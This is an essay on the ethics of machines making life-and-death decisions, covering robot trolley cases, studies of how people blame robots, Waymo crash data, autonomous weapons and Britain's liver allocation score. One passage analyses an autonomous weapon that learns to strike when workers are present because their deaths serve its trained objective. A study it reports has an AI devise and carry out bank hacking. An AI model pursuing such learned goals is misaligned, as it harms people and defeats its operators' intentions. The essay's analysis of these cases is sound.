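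One person's right normally goes with somebody else's duty. The philosopher Jeff McMahan says that a falling boulder cannot violate a right, because it cannot be subject to a moral constraint. If the robot has no duties either, it is hard to see how its push violates the man's right. Eggert is unwilling to say that he just had bad luck, as if lightning had struck him. She considers Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, but doubts that it is coherent to say this of things that cannot have duties. She is also not satisfied with a robot that only acts as though it had duties, because she thinks that complying with a duty requires knowing that one has it.

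But the man on the bridge can have a right even if the robot has no duty. If someone lets a savage dog loose in a playground, the children have a complaint against its owner even though the dog has no duties. Likewise, the man can have a right that the railway neither push him nor set up a machine to push him. We would still need to explain why the man on the side track, who also has a right not to be killed, has no similar complaint against the railway for installing the controller. This is the original trolley problem, and it is about as hard to solve with robots as with people.

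### Judging the people who deploy the robot

Another answer is to treat the push as the act of whoever installed the robot. They plan for somebody's body to stop the trolley, so there is again a human agent who intends to use the man who is pushed. A test proposed by the philosopher Johann Frick supports this view. He divides a procedure into stages and allows it only if each stage is justifiable to each person at the time, including stages that a machine carries out as a surrogate for a human agent. Nobody could justify the push to the man as he goes over the railing, so the railway may not adopt the procedure.

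Francis and Karhu reject this test for machines, and their main example is strong. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have the same disease but different blood types. The disease will take one of three equally likely forms, each of which spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. Giving all three a drug would kill the patient who would have lived and save the others. A doctor who gave the drug knowing that Ali would otherwise survive would be killing him to save two people, and most of us would balk at that. But suppose someone must decide irreversibly, before the disease takes one of these forms, whether to program a medical robot to give the drug. Programming the robot to do so cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and it seems permissible, even though the form of the disease will be known when the robot gives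 the drug.

To support this verdict, they imagine a separate drug for each patient. Ali's drug halves his risk of dying and affects nobody else, so a doctor who doesn't know which form the disease has taken may surely give it to him. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's, and giving all three has the same effect as giving the shared one. They reply to Frick that once we have justified programming and deploying the robot, there is no further human action to justify when it gives the drug.

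The program in this example is justified by the programmer's ignorance, not by the robot's lack of intentions. Francis and Karhu would also allow a human doctor to give the drug if she didn't know which form the disease had taken. The machine differs only in that it can carry out the decision after the facts are known, when a person would be tempted to stop. They suggest limiting the claim to cases where nobody can interfere later, since otherwise it might be right to program the robot and then right to switch it off once someone knew that Ali would die.

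They also argue from deterrence. If the police announced that robots would answer any hostage-taking with overwhelming force, killing hostages and kidnappers alike, perhaps nobody would take hostages. It could then be permissible to program the robots this way, even though it would be wrong for an operator to order such an attack. The deterrent works only while everybody believes the threat. A kidnapper who hadn't heard about the policy, or didn't care about dying, would get the hostages killed. The argument doesn't apply to the footbridge robot in any case, since announcing its presence doesn't stop trolleys from running away.

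The argument from ignorance does seem to apply to the bridge. Suppose each of the six people was equally likely to end up in any of the six positions. Without the robot, each has a five in six chance of dying, and with it a one in six chance, so all of them would have reason to want it. Francis and Karhu don't claim that this is always enough. They discuss a machine that would choose ten of a hundred paraplegic children by lottery and kill them in medical experiments that cure the other ninety. They accept that using it may be wrong, on the grounds that there is something especially wrong about killing children to use their bodies. But the robot on the bridge also uses a man's body. The risks would not really be equal either, since only people heavy enough to stop a trolley would be in danger on the bridge.

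Eggert's remaining suggestion is a new category of action, "autonomising", alongside doing harm and allowing it. Autonomising might have the same moral weight as doing harm, while preserving the distinction between what we do and what merely happens. This has some appeal for the driverless car whose response nobody chose, but it does little to solve the problem until somebody says when autonomising is permissible. Francis and Karhu come closer to a rule. They compare programming a machine to acquiring a disposition, as a person does when she trains herself to react in a certain way. They consider, without endorsing, the idea that we may program a machine to do whatever an impartial person would be allowed to become disposed to do. Becoming disposed to do wrong may be bad for a person, but not for a machine.

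The new category seems unnecessary, at least for the footbridge case. The railway can foresee what the robot will do, and the man has a claim against the railway arranging it.

### An unknown objective

When a machine kills someone, it is harder to judge the killing by looking at the people who deployed the machine if they don't know what it was trying to do. Eggert uses two familiar cases from the ethics of war. In one, a bomber attacks an unjust enemy's weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die. In the other, a bomber attacks civilians on purpose, to demoralise the enemy. Many people accept the first attack and condemn the second, even if the same number of civilians die.

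Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills several civilians beside it. If its objective was the factory, and it had correctly calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, the attack may have been justified. If somebody had hacked it to kill civilians, and it destroyed the factory only by accident, the attack was wrong. The wreckage would look the same in either case. Eggert concludes that if we don't know why the weapon did what it did, we lack information we need to assess the deaths.

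Investigators can question a human crew and read their orders. They can also read a weapon's instructions, but its learned objective may differ from what anyone intended. If developers train a weapon to reduce the enemy's output of shells, it might learn to strike in the middle of a shift, because killing the workers also reduces output. The deaths would then serve the weapon's objective, even though the commander wanted only the machinery destroyed and sincerely thinks of the deaths as a side effect. The weapon's behaviour would be closer to the second bomber's, even though the commander's intention matches the first's.

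Philosophers disagree about whether intentions affect what is permissible. Those who think they don't would still have a practical reason to find out a weapon's objective, because a weapon that targets workers will probably do so again. Engineers could simulate attacks on a full factory and an empty one to see whether the weapon delays its attack until workers arrive. A commander who sent the weapon without such a test would have little basis for claiming afterwards that the deaths were only a side effect.

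## What experiments show about people's judgements

Since 2015, psychologists have presented members of the public with cases much like the matched pair. They describe a life-and-death decision, tell some people that a person made it and others that a machine did, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the rest of the story stays the same, any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from whether a person or a machine made the decision.

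### The runaway train in the coal mine

The best-known series of experiments began with *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which asked 316 people about a trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants judged what the repairman or robot was allowed to do and how much blame to assign afterwards. They expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner.

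Later work has cast doubt on that finding. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reexamined the answers of 127 people in the first experiment. About 74 percent had thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65 percent for the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They add that people in later American replications applied the same norms to both.

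The difference in blame has held up better in later studies. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz repeated the story with pictures of the decider. Komatsu and colleagues tested the story in Japan. In some versions, the decider opens a chute that drops a heavy cart in front of the train, and the lone miner falls with it. The table shows average blame, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

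| Experiment | Person acts | Person does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, US, switch (mechanical-looking robot) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, US, chute (no pictures) | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US, chute | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

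People always blamed the man more for acting than for standing by. With the robot, the gap was smaller, absent or reversed. This difference between the man and the robot is fragile, though. The first row comes from an experiment with 633 people, and the difference vanished among those whose version described directing the train "toward the single miner". A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce it. Across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, the difference averaged a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, according to Komatsu and colleagues. In those studies, people blamed the robot and the man differently only for doing nothing.

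This matters for the junction, where both the woman and the controller turn the trolley. On the pooled evidence, people blame a machine about as much as a person for turning the trolley, but in two of the experiments above they blamed the machine much less. Malle and Scheutz also included an AI with no body that watched the mine through surveillance cameras, and it closely resembles the controller. People's blame for this AI followed the same pattern as their blame for the repairman. So did their blame for a humanoid robot, although it had the same description as the other robot and differed only in the drawing. Malle and Scheutz conclude that a robot's looks affect moral judgement, but in their first experiment the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant.

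The average ratings also understate how much the machine was blamed by people who thought it could be blamed. In the three experiments with pictures, 23 to 36 percent of participants said that it made no sense to blame a machine, and some of them set the blame slider to zero, which lowered the average. In Japan fewer people, 16 to 19 percent, rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement.

A larger limitation is that nobody asked participants whether anything was lost when a robot made the decision. The experiments measured blame, but a moral loss need not be anyone's fault. The dead miner's daughter could think the robot blameless and still wish that someone had understood what was happening to her father.

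### Lifeguards, drones and crashes

In rescue experiments, people did not judge robots only by how many lives they saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a robot could save either two people who had caused an accident or one innocent victim. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent victim. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a version at sea in which two drunk people cause the emergency. Participants condemned a robot for saving the pair but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

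This fits Kamm's point that someone who creates a danger may be more morally liable to suffer it, but it is odd that people would expect only the robot to act on that. Perhaps they make allowances for a human lifeguard who has to choose in a hurry, and see no reason to do so for a robot. If so, they hold both to the same standard but excuse the human for not meeting it.

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, found something similar in three studies of a military dilemma. Launching a drone strike would stop a terrorist but endanger a child, and cancelling it would save the child but risk an attack. Participants applied the same norms to human and artificial deciders but blamed them differently. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and artificial agents about equally for either, according to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents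 are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. One possible explanation is that a pilot who launches can cite his orders as a justification, and people don't think of a machine as having that justification.

Other researchers find no difference. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and war, and people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine. Studies of car crashes contradict one another. In one, people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash. In another, people judged the automated crash more harshly and thought its victims deserved more compensation.

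General theories need some care because the results are so mixed. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions. That would explain why people are more willing to blame a robot that lets four miners die, but it explains less well why they condemned the robot at sea for saving the larger number.

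### Who people want to decide

All of these experiments ask people to judge a decision after telling them who made it. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), asked whether machines should make such decisions at all. In nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, people mostly thought they should not. This aversion was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. Giving the machine more expertise, or only an advisory role, showed some promise for reducing the aversion but did not eliminate it.

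Later work suggests that the aversion is more selective than the title implies. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* gives the example of medicating a patient by force. People accept this decision from a human but not from a machine, even when the circumstances and consequences are the same. Yet they accept both human and machine nurses disobeying an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. If people disliked machines making any moral decision, they should object to both. They may object to a machine imposing something on a patient but not to it declining to do so.

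Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, make a different distinction, between deciding what is right and checking that others follow agreed rules, such as a clothing company's ban on suppliers that use forced labour. In five studies, people rated AI more highly than humans in the checking role. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has no ulterior motives, whereas a human inspector may be under pressure from colleagues who want the cheap supplier. Participants seem to accept something like Young's argument that a machine at least can't act from a bad motive. However, these are commercial cases, and checking a supplier's records is very different from choosing who dies. The closest life-and-death case is probably MacIntosh's refugee checklist, but even that may not fit the people who most need a good decision.

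*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which concerns war. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people across China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI supported a human decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third. Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In every country, people supported fully autonomous lethal force least.

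This does not by itself show a special objection to machines that kill. Suppose that making a use lethal lowers support by 15 points, and that removing the human lowers it by 20, whether or not the use is lethal. Autonomous killing would then come last, 35 points down, even if nobody minded the combination more than its two parts. The drop would have to be larger than 35 points to show a special objection. The survey contains better evidence of one, because some respondents held that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions, and this view was related to their answers about autonomous lethal force but had little connection with their support for military AI in general.

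The best predictor of support overall was whether people thought AI was generally beneficial. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their own side couldn't go without it. All respondents answered before the drone deaths in Zaporizhzhia that July, so opinion may have shifted since.

### When a person and an AI swap roles

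Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people assign blame by swapping the roles of a person and an AI in stories about hacking bank accounts, in which nobody dies. One party gives an instruction and the other carries it out. The instruction is either to hack the accounts or only to make money, in which case the hacking is the second party's own idea. About 160 Britons and Americans in each of the two experiments rated blame from 0 to 100.

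An AI that thought of the hacking and did it received 74 points of blame on average, compared with 94 for a person. The averages for hacking on someone else's orders were 47 for an AI and 87 for a person, and those for giving the order were 57 and 87. People therefore blamed the AI less than a human in each role, but they were far from treating it as a mere tool.

This case is more like Sparrow's aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers than like the junction, because the act is plainly wrong. It also bears on the responsibility gap. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that had built the AI, people blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. In one version the company had released the system knowing that it could attack banks, and people gave the company 78 points of blame. People evidently do blame the makers as well as the machine. But in the other version the company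 had skipped its safety tests, so it was at fault in both. The experiment doesn't show whom people would blame if the company had done nothing wrong.

### Letting an AI change one's mind

People who wouldn't let an AI make a moral decision may still let it influence their own. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of trolley-style dilemmas. Some answered alone. Others joined a video call with six actors posing as fellow participants, or heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI. The voice gave one group only its answer, and gave another group a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that most people would reject.

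On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, people who heard only the answers scored 1.56, those who also heard reasons scored 1.23, and those on the call with the actors scored 1.12. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but each group had only about 40 people, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that an AI with reasons is as influential as a crowd. The researchers also describe the index rather confusingly, as a distance from answers that they derived from the group who answered alone.

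The difference between spoken and written answers was more striking. On the video call, 56 percent of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote privately, compared with only 2.6 percent among those who heard the AI's reasons. The researchers infer that the reasons really changed people's minds. They may be right, but people also have less cause to hide disagreement from a machine, which can't think badly of them. One participant who had heard only the AI's answers, without reasons, called it "simply a soulless machine". People seem to have deferred considerably more to the AI when it added a couple of sentences of argument.

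### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the most famous survey in this area, was a website that collected about 40 million answers on whom a driverless car should spare when it can't spare everyone. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the car made the decision in every scenario, so the answers can't show whether people would prefer a human to decide.

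The experiments can't settle whom the car should spare either. The philosopher John Harris objects that a choice does not become moral because many people prefer it. LaCroix similarly objects to scoring cars by how well they agree with the public. For example, respondents preferred to spare the young, but Germany's ethics commission prohibited any distinction by age. If the commission was right, a car built to follow the respondents' preference would make wrong choices.

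### Expecting errors and objecting to the decider

Harris's objection applies to the other experiments too. Even if nearly everyone thought that nothing was lost when the controller turned the trolley, they could be mistaken. Opinion matters more directly to Sparrow's argument from convention, which depends on how people understand killing by machine. The nine-country survey gives that argument some support as applied to autonomous weapons. The coal mine experiment gives it less, because people who saw the machine's choice as an insult to the lone miner would presumably have blamed the machine more than the man who made the same choice.

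For arguments that don't depend on convention, an aversion to machine deciders is evidence of a moral loss only if people are responding to the decider and not to the mistakes they expect it to make. Someone who tells a pollster that she opposes autonomous weapons may be picturing a drone that mistakes a wedding for a convoy. The coal mine experiments rule out this explanation in one sense, because the facts, the verdict and the deaths are the same whether a person or a machine decides. So do the stories about forced medication. Bigman and Gray come close to ruling it out, since people disliked even the machine decisions that turned out well.

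A person and a machine can produce the same outcome in one case without being equally accurate. If a drunk surgeon operates successfully, his patient can still object that he might easily have killed her, and people may object to a machine's good decision for the same reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell participants that the person and the machine make mistakes equally often over many cases, which none of these experiments clearly does.

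It would not be hard to test how strongly people prefer a human decider. Researchers could tell participants that a doctor and a program each choose the wrong patient for a scarce treatment in 3 cases out of 100, and ask which of them should choose. They could then raise the doctor's error rate until those who chose the doctor changed their minds. Someone who switches to the program when the doctor makes 4 mistakes has only a weak preference for a human decider. Participants who still prefer the doctor at 10 mistakes either value a human decision a great deal or don't believe the figures, and the researchers would need to ask which.

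### A real loss or unfamiliarity

An aversion that survived this test could still be a reaction to something new, and there are signs of this in the evidence. If a drawing of a robot can change how much people blame the robot, they are reacting partly to something with no moral importance. People who think AI is beneficial are also more likely to support its use in war, which suggests that their judgements partly reflect a general attitude to the technology. Most of the coal mine experiments took place before language models were in wide use, so participants had to imagine an advanced robot like those in films.

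On the other hand, people are wary of machines only in some roles, while unfamiliarity alone should make them wary in every role. They accept a machine nurse that refuses an order but reject one that medicates by force, and they prefer AI for checking rules. Unfamiliarity could explain some of this if people are more cautious about new things when the stakes are high, but a nurse's refusal to follow an order can have high stakes too.

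According to Bigman and Gray, people who object to machine deciders tend to think that machines lack a full mind. This explanation is the most interesting one for anyone who believes in a moral loss, because it is close to Eggert's claim that machines lack moral receptiveness. The public may be noticing what the philosophers describe. But disliking the idea of a machine deciding could also make people quicker to call it mindless.

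If the aversion fades as people get used to such machines, that would not tell us whether they had sensed a real loss. People were once uneasy in lifts without an attendant, and nobody now thinks they were sensing a moral loss. But people can get used to real losses too, just as someone who has always lived in a city may never miss the stars.

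## Weighing the loss against accuracy and consistency

Even if people who dislike machine deciders are sensing a real loss, a railway still has to choose whether the woman or the controller will run the junction, and the two are unlikely to be equally good at it. A matched pair leaves out this difference by giving both the same verdict. In practice, one will make more mistakes, and people will die as a result.

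### What a human decision costs at the junction

Say that the right setting of the lever always costs one life and the wrong setting costs five. A person choosing in a hurry gets it right 90 percent of the time, and a machine 99 percent. The expected number of deaths in each emergency is:

- with the person, 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.40
- with the machine, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04

Over a hundred emergencies, about 140 people die with the person in charge and 104 with the machine. If nothing else differs, keeping the person is justified only if a human decision is worth more than 0.36 of a life per emergency. That threshold is the gap between the error rates, 0.09, multiplied by the four extra deaths that a mistake causes. If the person were right 98 percent of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.04. Someone who would never accept 36 extra deaths in a hundred emergencies to keep decisions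 human might accept four.

This calculation gives a mistaken human decision the same value as a correct one, which is generous. When the woman misreads the track and kills five people instead of one, it is hard to see much value in a person having made the decision. If only her correct decisions have this value, each must be worth more than 0.40 of a life.

### Four ways to treat the loss

Some people would refuse to weigh a human decision against lives because they believe in an absolute bar on delegating life-and-death decisions, however many lives delegating would save. Germany's constitutional court treated the dignity of passengers on a hijacked aircraft as absolute, though it was not considering machines. Under an absolute bar, the railway must keep the woman at the switch even if she is wrong every time. The hardest case for this view is a junction with no staff at night, where a runaway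 trolley kills five people without the controller and only one with it. The bar rules out the controller even though there is no human decision to protect.

Strict priority for human decisions avoids this result. On this view, we compare options first by whether a person decides, and count lives only to break ties. At night no option includes a human decision, so the railway may install the controller. The view would also permit delegating one decision to prevent a hundred others from being delegated, which an absolute bar forbids. But it has consequences that are hard to accept. During the day, the woman must decide even if she is right only half the time and three people die on average instead of 1.04. The railway would also have to spend its whole safety budget on staffing junctions before repairing any brakes.

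A bar on delegation can instead give way when enough lives are at stake. Many people think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge to save five people but not to save a million, and they could take a similar view of delegation. Suppose the threshold is ten lives. The machine saves only 0.36 of a life per emergency, but 28 emergencies together pass the threshold, so it seems that the railway may not hand over the lever for a day but may hand it over for good. Counting each emergency separately would avoid this, but then the bar would never give way at the junction, however many people died there over the years. A threshold is also awkward because saving nine lives would not justify delegation but saving ten would. The bar could weaken gradually instead, but the view would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary weighing.

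In ordinary weighing, the loss counts as one drawback among others. Purves and colleagues treat their objection about the right reasons this way, and Eggert's conflict between reducing harm and repairing it can be treated the same way. One of those colleagues, Bradley Strawser, also holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. That principle favours replacing soldiers with machines, but Strawser thinks the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override it. The philosopher Erich Riesen also weighs the reasons on each side, but argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that the reasons in favour are stronger than Strawser allows.

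Ordinary weighing has trouble with small benefits to large numbers of people. Suppose a country could replace its juries in murder trials with an equally accurate program, saving every taxpayer a few pence. If the loss to each defendant is finite, enough pence will outweigh it. This seems wrong for the same reason that killing somebody to cure any number of headaches does. The natural fix is to count only lives, or harms nearly as serious, against the loss. With that restriction, ordinary weighing looks easier to defend than the alternatives, at least for the junction. It can treat 36 deaths and four deaths differently, and it doesn't depend on how one groups the emergencies.

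### Decisions, deaths and dilemmas

The comparison also depends on how often the loss occurs. The 0.36 figure assumes one loss per decision. If the loss occurs with every death instead, the machine is worse only when a death it causes is at least 35 percent worse than a death caused by a person, because 1.04 × 1.35 is about 1.40. If everyone whose life is at stake has a claim to a human decision, all six people at the junction have one, including the survivors, and each claim would have to be worth only 0.06 of a life to cancel the machine's advantage.

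The loss might also occur only in true dilemmas, where every option sacrifices somebody. In most emergencies, the side track is empty, and the decider only has to notice the trolley in time. Suppose 99 in every 100 emergencies are like this, and the wrong setting still kills five people while the right one kills nobody. With the same error rates, each of these easy emergencies causes an average of 0.50 deaths with the person and 0.05 with the machine. If either the person or the machine has to handle every emergency, keeping the person leads to about 45 more deaths for every dilemma, so having a human decide that dilemma would have to be worth that many lives.

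The loss seems most plausibly concentrated in dilemmas. Eggert's moral receptiveness includes seeing that something is lost whichever way one chooses, but nothing is lost when a trolley is diverted onto an empty side track. It would be odd to count every death as involving this loss. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people because it failed to get round a building, and no one had made a decision about them that a person could have made better. Counting every decision that affects someone's chance of dying would include each time a car brakes behind a lorry, and hardly anybody thinks that something of value is lost when software does that.

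Still, people may have a claim to a human decision even when there is no dilemma. If Susienka is right, a defendant deserves a judge who appreciates what a life sentence will mean for him, even when the sentence is obviously correct. Her examples are slow decisions about a particular person, so a rough rule might be that the loss occurs in dilemmas and in decisions of that kind, both of which are very rare in driving.

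### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The company also estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 95 percent.

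The company has an obvious interest in these results, but other researchers have found similar ones. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by an American road safety institute of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After excluding duplicate records and scrapes too minor for a human driver to report, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the cars had 4 percent more crashes than people, though they drove relatively few miles there.

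None of these figures measures lives saved. Fatal crashes are rare, and Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. A car that seriously hurts far fewer people probably also kills fewer, but nobody has shown this directly. Zipper (2026) was more sceptical in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January, six months before the IIHS study. The title is now out of date for injuries but still accurate for deaths.

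Zipper's other argument is that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. This matters to anyone who believes in a moral loss. If a city could save as many lives by lowering speed limits while people kept driving, it could have the safety without the loss, and the lives saved would no longer be a reason to delegate. Waymo answers that cities don't have to choose, which is true, since slower roads are safer for driverless cars too. But Zipper's argument does mean that one should compare the cars with the safest human driving a city could realistically achieve, as well as with the driving it has now.

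Waymo's comparison also includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. If we value having a person who understands what is at stake, these drivers offer very little of that understanding. The fairest comparison would be with a sober, attentive driver, who would also crash less. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in other research, but it cannot compare their crash rates on the road because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Preserving good human decisions therefore probably sacrifices less safety than the 82 percent reduction implies.

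Even so, it would be hard to justify keeping human drivers so that people make the decisions. Waymo estimates that its cars have one fewer serious crash than human drivers for about every five million miles. The World Economic Forum's *AI's trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions* puts a seasoned driver's experience at a few hundred thousand miles over a lifetime, so five million miles is the lifetime driving of perhaps a dozen people. Having those people make all their own driving decisions would have to be worth more than preventing one death or serious injury, and very few of those decisions would be dilemmas. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and it came from avoiding crashes rather than from making better choices about whom to hit.

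Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that the public has expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Believing that something moral is lost when a machine drives doesn't justify that expectation, because even a flawless car would lack whatever a human driver supplies, and a car that sometimes crashes may still save enough people to make up for the loss.

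### Arkin's case from soldiers' misconduct

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar comparison for war. According to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, his main point is that people are unreliable and commit war crimes alarmingly often, so an autonomous weapon only has to behave better than the average soldier. His main evidence was a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which a few in every hundred admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily.

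Arkin proposed a weapon with the laws of war and the rules of its mission built into its software. It could fire only if every condition was met, and would hold fire in cases of uncertainty. A human operator could override this, but the weapon would warn that the attack might be a war crime. The article compares one of Arkin's scenarios, about Taliban fighters at a funeral, with the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015. It argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself, because its rules would include the coordinates of protected sites and its sensors would recognise a red cross on a roof.

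This is plausible for a marked building on a list, but we can't tell from the survey how accurate the weapon would need to be. The soldiers admitted to hitting and kicking, not shooting, and the survey counted those who had ever done it, whereas a comparison with a machine needs the number of wrong decisions to fire. Suppose that 5 soldiers in a hundred each wrongly shoot one civilian during a tour, and that every soldier decides a hundred times whether to shoot. Together they make 5 wrong decisions in 10,000. A weapon that was right 99.9 percent of the time would make 10, even though one in twenty of the soldiers had wrongly shot a civilian. The true figures may be quite different, especially since many people would not admit to such a thing, but machines could still have to meet a very demanding standard even when a survey of soldiers is alarming.

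Arkin's evidence also supports his own design, not autonomous weapons in general. As the article concedes, another army could make firing the default. The drones in the reported 2024 test in Ukraine were instructed to attack whatever they found in an area, which is closer to firing by default than to Arkin's cautious design.

Requiring an autonomous weapon only to outperform the average soldier gives no value to the human decision itself. Someone who weighs the loss of that decision would want the weapon to be better by some margin. The margin can be small where soldiers behave badly, since a decision made in anger or contempt isn't worth much protection, but it should be larger where the alternative is a disciplined unit whose members take care over each shot.

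Riesen thinks an autonomous weapon would be preferable to human-controlled drones even if it were no more accurate, because states should spare their soldiers psychological harm and guilt as well as death. He imagines a strike on three terrorists that would also kill three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes in secret. Even if both would make the same mistake, he prefers the panel, because he thinks being a little culpable is much less than an eleventh as bad as bearing all the blame. He compares this to pain, where he thinks it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel a hundred.

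Saving soldiers from trauma is a real benefit and counts in favor of the machine. The argument about culpability is less convincing. When a group wrongly kills three civilians, the act is bad mostly because of the harm to the civilians, and that harm is the same however large the group is. Riesen says that spreading responsibility won't change how the weapon behaves, but it could lead people to test the weapon less carefully if each engineer expects to bear only a small share of the blame.

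### Like cases and shared errors

People often claim consistency as a separate advantage of machines. Two patients with the same illness and the same prospects may get different answers because they saw different doctors, or the same doctor on different days. The patient who loses out has a complaint even if either answer would have been reasonable, because nothing about him explains the difference. A program can give both patients the same answer every time. Unlike most of what a human decider supplies, consistency clearly matters to the person whose life is at stake.

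Consistency is worth less when the answer is wrong. A program that refused treatment to everyone with an unusual symptom would treat like cases alike, but that wouldn't help the patients it refused. Consistency also isn't always a sign of good judgement. In the kidney experiments, the language models gave far more uniform answers than people did, and almost never treated a case as too close to call.

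A consistent decision-maker also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a health service makes decisions in batches of 1,000, with an error rate of 3 percent. If different doctors make the decisions and their mistakes are independent, the service will average 30 errors per batch. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically falls from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5, so nearly every batch will have between 15 and 45 errors. If one program makes all the decisions and its errors are fully shared, 97 percent of batches will have no errors and 3 percent will have 1,000. The average is still 30, but the standard deviation is about 171.

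In most real cases, errors are neither fully independent nor fully shared. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, from 0 for independent to 1 for fully shared, the standard deviation of the number of errors in n decisions with error rate p is √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 5 to about 54. Doctors read the same textbooks and may share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but a single program's errors will usually be closer to fully shared.

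Even if every death counts the same, it may matter whether errors come thirty at a time or, less often, a thousand at a time. A hospital that can treat 30 people after a mistake might collapse under 1,000, which would cause further deaths. But someone is more likely to notice a mistake that affects everyone, and one correction can then fix it everywhere, whereas a thousand doctors have to learn one at a time. Which of these effects matters more depends on how quickly someone finds the mistake and whether the organisation acts on it.

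### The British liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers has run into all of these difficulties. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the health service used to offer livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre then went by its patients' estimated need. Two equally ill people could have different chances because of where they lived. Since March 2018, most livers from brain-dead donors whose hearts are still beating go first to a named patient on a national list. A formula called the transplant benefit score determines the order for most adults. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive without a transplant, another how long they would survive with one, and the score reflects the difference over five years.

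The score is much simpler than the AI systems discussed so far, and surgeons can still turn a liver down. But for many patients, it determines who gets the next chance to live. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service hoped to gain more years of life from the same livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The results so far are mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 percent of adults who joined the ordinary waiting list before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined afterwards, the proportion was between 6 and 12 percent, depending on when they joined. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted the scheme, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the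 score. There is therefore less evidence of a benefit to weigh against any loss to patients from using a formula than there is for Waymo's cars.

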